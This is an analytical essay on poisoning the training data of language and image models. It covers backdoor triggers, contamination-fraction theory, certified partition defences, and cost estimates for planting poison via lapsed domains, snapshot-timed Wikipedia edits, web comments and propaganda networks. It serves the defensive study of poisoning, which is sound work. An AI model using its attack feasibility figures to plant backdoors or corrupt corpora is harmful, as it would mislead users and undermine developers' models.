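Under total variation or Wasserstein loss, a fraction ε of bad data adds an error of order ε, averaged over all text. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model with only 250 documents. Their attack success rate covers only text that contains the trigger, so it can be high while the average error stays small.

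Suppose every document is 1,680 tokens long, the average length of the poisoned ones. The largest corpus then contains n = 155 million documents, m = 250 of them poisoned, so

ε = m/n = 0.0000016.

Learning the contaminated mixture instead of the clean distribution P changes the probability of any event by at most ε. If a model learned the mixture perfectly and wrote a million documents, we would expect fewer than two to resemble the poison. For this corpus, the theorems guarantee almost no overall harm.

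The attacker cares about a different quantity, the probability of gibberish once the trigger has appeared. If M stands for the mixture, this is

M(gibberish | trigger) = M(trigger and gibberish) / M(trigger).

When the trigger never occurs in clean text, the numerator and the denominator both equal ε, so the ratio is 1. A model that learned the mixture perfectly would answer every triggered prompt with gibberish, however small ε is.

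In this case the trigger has probability zero under P, so P doesn't determine the right answer. Users expect a model to ignore an odd string and carry on in plain English, but whether it does depends on how it generalizes, and even perfect knowledge of P would not guarantee it.

### The local contamination fraction

The following calculation is original, although learning theorists have used the same idea in proofs. Suppose all m poisoned documents contain a certain trigger or topic, and k clean documents contain it too. The poisoned share of the documents that contain it is

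local contamination fraction = m / (m + k).

Corpus size matters only if it affects k. The table shows the local fraction for 250 poisoned documents in two corpora, one a hundred times as large as the other.

| Clean documents with the trigger or topic | k, n = 100 million | Local fraction | k, n = 10 billion | Local fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 96% | 1,000 | 20% |
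| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 2.4% | 1 million | 0.025% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.25% | 10 million | 0.0025% |

If a string never appears in clean text, the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs does not depend on n. For a common topic, k grows with n, so the attacker again needs a fraction of the corpus. If a topic appears in one document in a thousand, reaching a local fraction of 10 percent takes about 11,000 poisoned documents in the smaller corpus and 1.1 million in the larger one, which is still far less than 10 percent of either corpus.

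A single topic often makes up only a small share of real training data. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) counted nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million images used to train image generators. The word "dog" appears in the captions of about 600,000 images, or 0.1 percent. More than 92 percent of the nouns each appear with fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04 percent. To change what a model draws for one word, an attacker has to outweigh only the clean images for that word and closely related words.

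"Sculpture" appears in 0.032 percent of the captions, but 0.98 percent contain "sculpture" or a related word. The relevant k is therefore between 190,000 and 5.9 million, depending on how much the model learns about sculptures from images of related things.

The formula fits Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. Their trigger appeared only in poisoned examples, so k stayed at zero, and adding harmless examples made hardly any difference. Graf and colleagues' brand-preference experiments fit less well. Clean text presumably mentions the companies, so k should have been about eleven times as large for the larger model, yet similar amounts of poison had similar effects on both models. The larger model may have needed fewer examples, or the poison may have made comparisons that are rare in clean text, which would keep k small.

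A high local fraction does not guarantee that a backdoor works. In the gibberish experiments, the backdoor failed with 100 documents, although the local fraction was 1, the same as with 250. The formula leaves out how many examples a model needs to learn a rule. It also treats the documents with the trigger as a separate dataset. But a model learns from millions of other documents to continue English text in English, and some of that learning probably carries over to prompts with an unfamiliar string.

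An attacker does not necessarily need a majority either. Shan and colleagues made models draw the wrong animal for "dog" with 500 to 1,000 mislabelled images. They tested pretrained models as well as new ones, so one cannot simply divide these numbers by 600,000.

### Trigger strength in a single neuron

The number of examples a model needs may depend on how strongly the trigger stands out. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, analyse this in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The data form two equally common classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, moves each of these points a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives it the label of the other class. Here π is the poison fraction, unrelated to the number 3.14, and α is the strength of the trigger. The classifier is a quadratic neuron,

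f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c,

and the sign of f(x) is the predicted class. Training chooses w, β and c to minimize squared error.

Without feature learning, β is zero and the classifier is linear. The poisoned points shift the weights w in the trigger direction by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered test point lies a distance α along that direction, so its score changes in proportion to πα². As the poison fraction π falls, the attacker must increase α in proportion to π^(−1/2) to keep the change in score constant.

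With feature learning, the direction u aligns with the trigger, so the squared term detects the trigger. The term's weight β is proportional to πα², and its value on a triggered point is proportional to α². The score therefore changes by an amount proportional to πα⁴, and α has to grow only like π^(−1/4) to keep this change the same size as π shrinks.

The next table shows the trigger strength at which the attack works on 90 percent of triggered points, in a case where 93 percent of clean points get the right label. Strength is in units of the natural spread of the data in the trigger's direction, and the values are calculated from Seddik and Seddik's formulas for small π.

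| Poison fraction π | Without feature learning | With feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 250 | 19 |
| 0.0001% | 2,500 | 60 |

In both cases the accuracy on clean points changes only in proportion to π², so ordinary tests would miss the attack.

Seddik and Seddik present their result as the theoretical counterpart of the finding that poisoning takes a near-constant number of documents, but their law is about the fraction of the data that is poisoned. If the number of poisoned examples is fixed and the corpus becomes 22 times as large, the attacker needs a trigger 4.7 times as strong without feature learning and 2.2 times as strong with it. If the trigger stays the same, as it did in the pretraining experiments, both versions of the law require the attacker to poison a fixed fraction of the data, so the number of poisoned examples must grow with the corpus.

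The theory agrees better with the experiments if we treat a string that never occurs in clean text as an extreme case. Clean data then have no spread in the trigger's direction, so the trigger is infinitely strong in the units of the table, and any positive fraction of poisoned data is enough. This corresponds to k = 0. But the theory assumes unlimited data, in which even the smallest positive fraction contains unlimited examples, so it cannot explain why 100 poisoned documents fail and 250 succeed.

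It also sets u to the ideal direction instead of training it. When Seddik and Seddik trained all the parameters together, the overlap between u and the trigger was between 0.6 and 0.95 of its maximum. They checked the two scaling laws on simulated points with the averages and covariances of three image collections. For poison fractions from 1 to 36 percent, the measured exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4. Even 1 percent is thousands of times the share of poison in the largest pretraining run.

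Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, reach a result that looks like the opposite. They study linear classifiers and let the trigger in the training data differ in strength from the one at test time. If the test trigger stays fixed, the attack works best at a moderate training strength and gets weaker beyond it. With squared error, the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger direction is proportional to

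α / (B + Cα²),

where B and C are positive constants. Poisoned points that lie very far out need only a small weight to end up on the intended side. Multiplying this weight by a fixed test strength gives a curve with a peak. Seddik and Seddik use the same α in training and testing, so they in effect multiply by α, and the curve levels off instead.

Flynn and colleagues also find that a trigger does the most damage when it points in the direction where the data vary least. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies the same, although they state the reverse in their commentary. In text, the closest equivalent to such a direction is a string that writers never use.

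### How many clean examples an answer needs

Suppose the most data-efficient method needs s clean examples to label a particular input correctly. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) conjectures that no method trained on n examples can then tolerate more than about n/s poisoned ones. If s is 10,000 and n is 100 million, the limit is on the order of 10,000. The conjecture assumes an attacker who knows the clean distribution and can both add and remove examples.

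To argue for the conjecture, suppose the right label depends on which of two distributions produced the data, and the total variation distance between them is δ. Telling them apart takes at least about 1/δ clean examples. By the same coupling as in the adaptive model, an attacker can turn a sample of size n from one into a sample from the other by changing δn examples on average. If 1/δ examples are also enough to tell the distributions apart, then s is about 1/δ, so the attacker changes about n/s examples.

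Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture in a few simple settings. One of them, instance memorization, is close to the problem of rare inputs. It has M equally common inputs, and knowing the label of one does not help predict the label of another. A method has to see an input to know its label, which takes about M random examples, so the limit is about n/M poisoned examples. This is also k, the expected number of clean examples of that input. The attack therefore succeeds once m is comparable to k, that is, once the local contamination fraction is no longer small. If a fact appears ten times in clean text and nothing else in the corpus supports it, about ten false statements are enough to make it unreliable, whatever the size of the corpus.

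The conjecture cannot hold for every task with noisy labels. Suppose 51 percent of the clean examples of an input carry label A and 49 percent carry label B, so A is the best prediction. A majority vote needs about 4,100 examples to choose A with probability 0.9. For a million examples, the conjecture gives a limit of roughly 240 poisoned ones, but an attacker has to relabel about 10,000 to overturn the majority. As the split approaches 50–50, the number of examples needed to learn the label rises by a larger factor than the number needed to attack it falls. The ratio between the attacker's requirement and the conjectured limit therefore grows without bound, so constant factors cannot account for the discrepancy.

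### An attacker who knows the question

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, give the attacker one more advantage. The attacker sees both the clean sample and the test question, and then replaces a fraction η of the examples so that the learner gets this one question wrong. If the class of rules that the learner considers contains one that fits the clean distribution perfectly, the lowest achievable error is of order

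d · η.

Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. More data does not reduce this error if η stays the same.

The factor d arises because the attacker can concentrate on a small part of the data. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with d different coins that appear equally often in the data. Only about n/d of the examples concern any one coin, so an attacker who changes ηn examples can corrupt a share ηd of the examples for that coin. With η = 0.0001 and d = 1,000, the attacker changes one example in 10,000 overall and one in ten of the examples for the targeted coin. The share ηd is the local contamination fraction for an attacker who replaces examples instead of adding them.

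Poisoning does more damage when no rule fits the clean data perfectly. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the error beyond that of the best rule is then of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. In their argument for a single coin, with η = 0.0001, a learner that does well on clean data has to switch from answering "tails" to answering "heads" as the coin's probability of heads rises from about 0.49 to 0.51. This range contains 100 steps of width 2η, so in at least one step the learner's probability of answering "heads" rises by about 0.01, or √η. An attacker who can shift the apparent probability of heads by η in either direction can exploit that step. A learner that switches all at once gives the attacker a much larger gain, so the best methods randomize their answer when the evidence is nearly balanced.

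With the share of poisoned examples in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, dη exceeds 1 once d is above roughly 600,000. A network with billions of parameters can probably fit arbitrary labels on many more inputs than that, so the bound would give it no protection. If d is fixed, however, a fixed number m of poisoned examples becomes harmless as the corpus grows, because dm/n goes to zero.

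If d grew in proportion to the models and their data in the main pretraining runs, dm/n stayed constant, which would also help explain why a constant number of documents was enough. It would not explain the fine-tuning results, because the model stayed the same in those experiments.

Both groups' theorems assume that the test question comes from the clean distribution. They therefore cover rare facts, but errors on a trigger that never appears in clean text don't count. The theorems also allow the attacker to prepare different poison for every question, while an attacker who publishes web pages has to choose the targets in advance.

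### Certificates that count documents

Another kind of guarantee applies to one answer at a time and limits the number of poisoned documents instead of their share. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain it for classifiers with a simple procedure:

1. Compute a number from the content of each training example with a fixed formula, called a hash function, and use it to assign the example to one of several separate parts.
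2. Train one model on each part.
3. Let all the models vote on a new input, and choose the most popular answer.

Adding or removing one example affects only one part, and so at most one vote. An answer therefore cannot change unless the number of added and removed examples exceeds half the gap in votes between the winner and the runner-up.

Suppose 25 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, classify an email, and 17 vote "legitimate" and 8 vote "spam". Four poisoned examples can change at most four votes, which would still leave a 13 to 12 majority for "legitimate". A fifth could reverse the majority, so the certificate for this email is 4, regardless of the training set's size. It holds even if the attacker has read all the clean data and coordinated the poisoned examples. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the old version may belong to one part and the new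 version to another.

The certificate guarantees that poisoning at most four training examples does not change the vote's answer. This also applies to inputs with a trigger, as long as the attacker needs poisoned data to make the trigger work.

The certificate cannot exceed half the number of parts, and using more parts leaves less data for each model. Levine and Feizi split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into 3,000 parts of about 20 images each. They certified at least half of the test images against 509 changes, and the vote was right on 93 percent of all test images. Results were worse on small colour photographs. With 50,000 photographs in 50 parts, the median certificate was 9 changes and the accuracy was 70 percent. With 250 parts, the accuracy fell to 56 percent and the median certificate to 5 changes, because the models disagreed more often.

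The loss of accuracy is larger on harder tasks. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) tested the method on 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 categories. A single model chose the right category 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 35.9 percent for a vote among 3 models and 18.3 percent for a vote among 16. They estimate the number of usable parts by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs for acceptable accuracy. The lethal dose conjecture uses the same ratio. Where the conjecture holds, no defence can do better than partitioning by more than a constant factor.

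In practice the method often resists more poison than it certifies. When Wang and Feizi poisoned 32 of the 1.28 million images, the backdoor worked on 70 percent of triggered images for a single model and on 23 percent for a vote among 16 models, each trained on one part of the data. Such a vote can certify resistance to at most 8 poisoned images. Each part had about the same share of poison as the whole dataset, but only two poisoned images on average. This was evidence, two years before the experiment with 250 documents, that the number of poisoned examples matters and not only their share.

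A certificate against 250 poisoned documents requires splitting the training data into at least 500 parts and training a model on each, even if all the models agree. Splitting 260 billion tokens into 500 parts leaves 520 million tokens in each. At 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, a five-hundredth of the original size. Few developers would accept an assistant made of models this small.

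*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) addresses further difficulties that arise with generated text. If poison changes one token, the later tokens follow a different text, so their certificates no longer apply. Voting on whole answers is also hard, because two models rarely produce exactly the same paragraph. Ghitu and Wicker therefore have the models vote on each token before any of them continues. They separately certify that no token changes and that a particular harmful text cannot appear. The second certificate usually tolerates more poison, because the attacker has to collect votes for one specific continuation.

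The largest experiment used a model with a billion parameters, fine-tuned to choose software tools. The 50,000 examples were divided into 500 parts of 100, with one model for each part. The median certificate was 249, almost the maximum, but the vote chose the right tool only 67 percent of the time, so the certificate guarantees a stable answer rather than a correct one. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

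Open-ended text was much harder to certify. Ghitu and Wicker divided a set of human preference judgments into 20 parts and used them to train three small language models. With the basic vote, they could certify on average only about the first six tokens of a response against one change to the data, and less than one token against nine changes. The vote did better than its certificates guarantee against an actual attack that altered 10 percent of the preference data, reducing the highest success rate from 49 to 6 percent.

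These certificates cover only the data used after pretraining. All the models in a vote start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining could be in all of them. If they then voted unanimously for the attacker's answer, that answer would receive a high certificate.

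## How much of a web corpus an outsider can write

A bound in terms of ε, or a certificate against m poisoned documents, helps a developer only if they can estimate how large ε and m could be. The training experiments don't measure this, because the researchers put the poison into the data themselves. An outsider has to get it there through the web. The inclusion probability is the probability that text placed on a web page ends up in the final training corpus.

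### Lapsed domains and edits to Wikipedia

Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of such a dataset someone could control by buying domains that have lapsed. The buyer can change the images at those addresses but not the captions.

In 2022, 0.71 percent of the 408 million images in LAION-400M, a list of image addresses for training image models, were on lapsed domains. Buying enough of these domains to control 0.01 percent of the images, about 41,000, would have cost at most $60 a year. Older lists tend to have more lapsed domains, but even a new list has some. Collecting the addresses for COYO-700M took nearly a year, and some domains lapsed in that time, so a buyer with $1,000 could have taken control of 0.1 percent of its images on the day it was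 released.

Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack by changing images in their own copy of LAION-400M and using it to train a model that matches images with captions. For each target, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset. The model mislabeled six of ten target images, and a safety filter based on it flagged nine of ten harmless images as unsafe. The $60 would have bought about 40 times as many images as they replaced for each target.

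They also looked for signs that somebody had already done this. Nearly half the images in LAION-400M had changed since its release, but they found nothing malicious in a sample of a few thousand domains. In a smaller dataset, one domain fitted the pattern, but its new owner was only using it to show advertisements.

Outsiders can also add text to a corpus through Wikipedia, because developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which appear twice a month. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves whatever an article contains at that moment. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edit records that 6.5 percent of malicious edits timed to a snapshot would get into the English snapshot. In other languages the figure ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent.

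*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* calls its 6.5 percent estimate conservative because it allows only one attempt per article and makes cautious assumptions about timing. The estimate is still not a realistic value of ε, because poisoning 6.5 percent of Wikipedia would require editing every article, and Wikipedia limits the rate of edits and blocks offenders. The figure is more useful as the chance that a given edit is included, about one in 15, before any filtering by the model developer.

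After Carlini and colleagues contacted the dataset publishers, the publishers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added a hash for each image so that downloaders can detect whether the file has changed. The researchers also added a hash check to the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had observed. The check is optional because it discards a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

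For Wikipedia, they suggested taking the snapshot in random order, or holding it back for a day so that editors could remove bad edits first. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots. Neither remedy works for a general web crawl, which has no trusted original to compare against and no editors.

### From a comment to a training document

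Graf and colleagues estimated the probability that text posted in a public comment ends up in a corpus built from a general crawl. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies the chances of passing each stage between the web page and the corpus. They sampled 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl snapshot, replaced existing comments in their own copies with short question-and-answer texts, and ran the pages through the open tools used for Olmo 3.

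| Stage | What has to happen | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | The page carries comments | 3.4% |
| Extraction | The inserted text remains when software reduces the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| Rule-based filters | The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| Language filters | The page counts as English | 40.4% |
| Quality filter | The page scores above the threshold for its topic | 47.1% |
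| All stages | | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5 percent of the pages, compared with 7.2 percent when the original comments were in place. Graf and colleagues do not regard this difference as significant. Rewording the inserted text made no significant difference either. The filters score whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the page around it.

At 0.13 percent, getting 250 documents into the corpus, the number that planted the gibberish backdoor, would take attempts on about

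250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages.

Graf and colleagues consider that number of attempts feasible with automation. Most would fail at once, since 96.6 percent of the sampled pages have no comments. Counting only pages with comments, about 6,300 attempts are needed. But in a larger count by Graf and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments allowed posting without an account. HalfLife does not account for moderators or spam protection.

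The 250 documents are also a poor guide to how many comments an attacker would need, because they were more than 30 times as long as the inserted comments, which averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. Around 10,000 comments would have to reach the corpus to supply the half a million tokens that shifted brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' larger models. To get that many in, an attacker would have to try to comment on more than seven million pages.

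Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13 percent with Wikipedia, which makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, the data pool behind Olmo 3. But their figure is a share of all crawled pages, most of which never reach the corpus, while Wikipedia's is a share of the documents that do. If all crawled pages passed the filters at the same 7.2 percent rate as pages with ordinary comments, the poisoned pages would make up 0.13/7.2, or nearly 2 percent, of those that remained. This is an upper limit for poisoning through comments, and reaching it would require a comment on every page that carries comments, which is more than eight billion pages for a crawl the size of Olmo 3's.

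Advertisers can also put their own text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the crawl. Nearly all the slots were empty because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl stores pages without running them. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the scripts, most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose text is not part of the page, and none of the text outside the frames came from an advertiser.

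Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes some kinds of poison much better than others. When Graf and colleagues rewrote pages that had passed the filters in this way, random characters survived on 1.2 percent of them, a planted trigger string on 6.7 percent, and a claim that one company is better than another on 65.3 percent. Rewriting would therefore block most attempts to plant the gibberish backdoor, but it keeps most plain false statements because a good paraphrase preserves meaning.

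HalfLife gives an order-of-magnitude estimate rather than a measurement of what happens in practice. Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test sites, to avoid harming anyone. Their filtering estimate comes from one open pipeline, and outsiders cannot inspect the crawlers and filters that the large AI companies run. The calculation also starts from pages that Common Crawl has already visited, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) notes that Common Crawl's coverage of the web is neither complete nor uniform. Graf and colleagues looked for duplicates within a sample from one snapshot, where deduplication had no effect on survival, whereas the Olmo developers looked for duplicates across 104 snapshots and removed about three quarters of the documents that had passed their rules.

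### How the pipeline changes the fraction

A simple formula shows how filtering and repetition change ε. Suppose a share ε₀ of the crawled documents are outliers. Let s be the share of documents that survive the pipeline and r the average number of copies of each survivor in the training data, with separate values for outliers and clean documents. The contamination fraction ε in training then satisfies

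ε/(1−ε) = ε₀/(1−ε₀) · (s_out · r_out)/(s_clean · r_clean).

If the pipeline treats both kinds of document alike, the last factor is 1 and the fraction stays the same, no matter how many documents the filters remove.

Zhang and colleagues studied tools that people use against AI crawlers, and their measurements allow an estimate of this factor. They ran the output of several tools through copies of the pipelines behind FineWeb and C4, two public text corpora. Poison Fountain serves text and code with deliberate errors, while Nepenthes is a crawler tarpit filled with meaningless prose. The row for English pages comes from their finding that 28.1 percent of the raw crawl is English, on the assumption that both pipelines remove everything else.

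| Documents | Survive FineWeb's pipeline | Survive C4's pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Random pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% |
| English pages from Common Crawl, approximately | 31% | 54% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% |
| Nepenthes pages imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% |

C4's pipeline would more than triple Poison Fountain's share of documents, from 0.1 percent of the crawl to 0.33 percent of the corpus, because it removes pages in other languages and the poison is in English. Among English pages alone, Poison Fountain's share would fall slightly after C4's filtering and by more than half after FineWeb's.

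The comparison with real documentation matters more for anyone asking a model technical questions. Most Poison Fountain text is written as technical documentation, and it survives FineWeb's pipeline about 40 times as often as genuine documentation does. The contaminated fraction of technical documentation could therefore rise sharply even as the fraction for the whole corpus falls. The factor of 40 is rough, because only about six of the 2,000 genuine documents survived.

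Filters for code let poisoned material through at nearly the same rate as ordinary material. StarCoder2's pipeline for preparing training code kept 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0 percent of ordinary code from GitHub. Human reviewers found defects in 66.5 percent of a sample of the poisoned code before filtering and in 65.2 percent of what remained afterward. Material from three published poisoning attacks also passed the filters at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for its clean counterparts.

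Filters that use a trained quality classifier are not necessarily safer. The classifier used for DCLM, another public corpus, passed 42.6 percent of Poison Fountain text and 11.2 percent of real English pages. Used alone, it would nearly quadruple the ratio of poison to clean English text. In the full DCLM pipeline, earlier rules removed almost all of the poison before the classifier ran, because of its format rather than its errors.

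The weight a developer gives each source also changes ε. Wikipedia supplied more than 75 percent of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018, and 1.5 percent of the Pile, a later corpus. If 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's articles were poisoned, and these were of average length, they would make up about 5 percent of BERT's data and 0.1 percent of the Pile. They would be about 0.004 percent of the documents in Dolma 3.

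Repetition affects both ε and m. If a developer repeats the highest-rated documents seven times, as in the Olmo developers' example, 36 poisoned documents with such ratings become about 250 copies. A model may, however, learn less from seven copies of one text than from seven different texts.

The fraction can also rise without new poison, because publishers withdraw good material. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that between 2023 and 2024, more than 28 percent of the best-maintained and most important sources in C4 completely blocked AI crawlers. If clean text shrinks by 28 percent and the outliers stay, the ratio of outliers to clean text grows by about 39 percent.

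Developers can try to move the factor in the opposite direction. Graf and colleagues suggest having extraction software treat comments separately from the rest of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing successive snapshots of a page to find new text from users. All three also remove legitimate comments, so the gain depends on how much larger a share of the poison they remove.

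A single ε for a multilingual corpus hides large differences, because sources differ between languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which assembles 118 million articles from state media, finds that such media make up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur. Whether this counts as contamination depends on the target P. A developer modeling everything people publish in Uyghur would include it, but for one modeling what people write without state direction, ε is at least 0.178. Without further assumptions, two targets 0.22 apart in total variation distance could then produce exactly the same data.

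### Deliberate campaigns

Some groups set out to contaminate training data. Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that Poison Fountain became public in January 2026 with the stated aim "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". It invites website owners to feed its output to AI crawlers. Landymore wrote at the time that it was unclear how many would take part and whether AI companies could easily filter out the output.

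Zhang and colleagues found that Common Crawl stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own feed in the first half of 2026. They also checked one independent website that used the service and found no record of it in Common Crawl. Poison Fountain depends heavily on one person, since its developer wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit community.

Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from the addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, including pages from Nepenthes and from a tarpit that a blogger had built. Zhang and colleagues then searched the part of FineWeb drawn from two 2025 crawls, more than 443 million documents, and found one page from Nepenthes, so for this source m is 1 and ε is about two in a billion. Undisclosed sites could have contributed more, and FineWeb's crawls end in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed. Zhang and colleagues did not train any models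 on the tools' output, so its effect on a model is unknown.

State-linked networks operate on a much larger scale. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on an open multilingual model, in February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed Pravda, a network of more than 190 pro-Russian websites. Pravda published over 3.6 million articles that year. Investigators concluded that its main purpose was apparently to flood the training data of language models rather than to reach human readers, a tactic now called LLM grooming.

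Olmo 3's pipeline kept about 1.2 percent of the crawled web documents. If Common Crawl had captured every Pravda article and the pipeline had kept them at the same rate, about 45,000 would have reached the final mix. This rough estimate is 180 times the 250 documents used in the gibberish experiment, but only 0.0014 percent of the mix. The real number could be much lower, because Olmo 3 keeps only English pages and removes near-copies.

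TildeOpen's developers responded by filtering state propaganda out of their Russian-language data, partly by topic. They know of no earlier model whose developers did this. Such filtering requires judging sources and subjects, which the usual quality filtering doesn't, and mistakes would remove genuine Russian writing.

### Effects through training and effects through search

Many AI assistants search the web before they answer, so a false page can affect an answer within days without entering a training corpus. Reports that a campaign has "poisoned" a model often describe this route. For example, AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This shows that a search summary can repeat a planted claim, but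 not that any model learned the claim in training.

The measurements of Russian influence on assistants' answers also mostly concern search. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers about the Latvian parliamentary election from four assistants that cite web sources. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6 percent cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. The share did not rise as the election approached, and the researchers attribute the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

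The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported or reinforced the claims, 31 percent used them without mentioning their origin, and 52 percent rebutted them. Demos drew particular attention to false material on sites that look reliable to a model searching the web.

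The problem is worst where few other sources exist. The Global Disinformation Index's brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately used topics with little or no mainstream coverage. The two models it tested, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of 128 answers. The local contamination fraction also applies here if it is calculated over the pages a search returns instead of the training documents. If a topic has no clean pages, a single false page is all the evidence. Because the topics were chosen for this weakness, the 70 percent figure does not apply to ordinary use.

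The best evidence for an effect through training comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its six studies document state-coordinated media in open training corpora, test the effect of such text in pretraining experiments, audit commercial models, and compare countries. Models describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is only a correlation, since those languages differ in many other ways, so the pretraining experiments are needed to test causation. Waight and colleagues conclude that government control of the media already influences models through their training data. Much of this material was presumably meant for human readers, so text can have a large effect on training even if nobody is targeting the models.

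To tell whether a false answer came from search or from training, one can ask the same model again with search switched off. If the false answer disappears, it came from search. If it remains, training is the more likely source, especially if models trained before the claim appeared online do not repeat it. For search, GDI proposes a regularly updated list of sites that assistants should exclude, which could take effect as soon as a provider adopts it. Graf and colleagues warn that a model that has already learned from poisoned data in pretraining may have to be retrained from scratch.

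## Whether poisoned documents behave like independent outliers

Huber's model draws every observation independently from the same mixture, so a poisoned document carries no information about the other poisoned documents, which clean documents are in the sample, or its own position in the data. On the web, each of these three assumptions can fail separately. A site's new owner controls all its pages, an attacker can read published corpora before writing anything, and an edit appears only in crawls made after it.

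### Whole sites instead of single documents

Suppose a corpus of one million documents comes from 100 sites with 10,000 documents each. An attacker has a 0.1 percent chance of capturing each site, independently of the others, and every document from a captured site is poisoned. The expected number of poisoned documents is 1,000, or 0.1 percent of the corpus, the same as if each document independently had a 0.1 percent chance of being poisoned. But the chance that the attacker captures no site is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. In the remaining cases, at least 1 percent of the corpus is poisoned.

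| What the attacker captures | Expected poisoned documents | Standard deviation | Chance of none | Chance of at least 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single documents | 1,000 | 32 | Practically zero | Practically 100% |
| Sites of 100 documents | 1,000 | 316 | 0.005% | 99.7% |
| Sites of 10,000 documents | 1,000 | 3,160 | 90% | 9.5% |

If each site has s documents, capturing whole sites makes the standard deviation √s times as large as with independent draws. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that the least central 99 percent of domains in Common Crawl have a median of 9 to 28 pages, while the roughly 900 most central domains average tens of thousands. The standard deviation is therefore three to five times as large for typical small sites and well over a hundred times as large for the largest.

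In the example with large sites, a guarantee calculated for ε = 0.001 fails for about one corpus in ten. A developer needs to assume ε = 0.01 for the guarantee to hold 99 percent of the time. The average damage can still be smaller than under independent draws. If the error grows like √ε, as it does for the sup-norm in one dimension with smoothness 1, it is about 0.03 under independent draws and averages about 0.01 when the attacker captures large sites. Similarly, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents in the corpus almost always gets them under independent draws, but seldom does by capturing large sites. Taking fewer documents from each of many more sites makes the contamination more predictable, but also makes it almost certain that some poison gets in.

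Comment campaigns come closest to independent draws, because they try to post on many unrelated pages. But Graf and colleagues detected comments by looking for the signatures of comment platforms, and sites that share a platform also share its spam filter, so if the filter improves, attempts on all those sites fail together. Buyers of lapsed domains and operators of propaganda networks, by contrast, control whole sites from the start.

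### Treating the source as the unit of corruption

*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) studies data in which whole sources are either honest or corrupt. Its motivating example is a phone keyboard that learns from millions of users which word people mean by a given typo. No single user supplies enough data, users differ, and some may be trying to sabotage the result.

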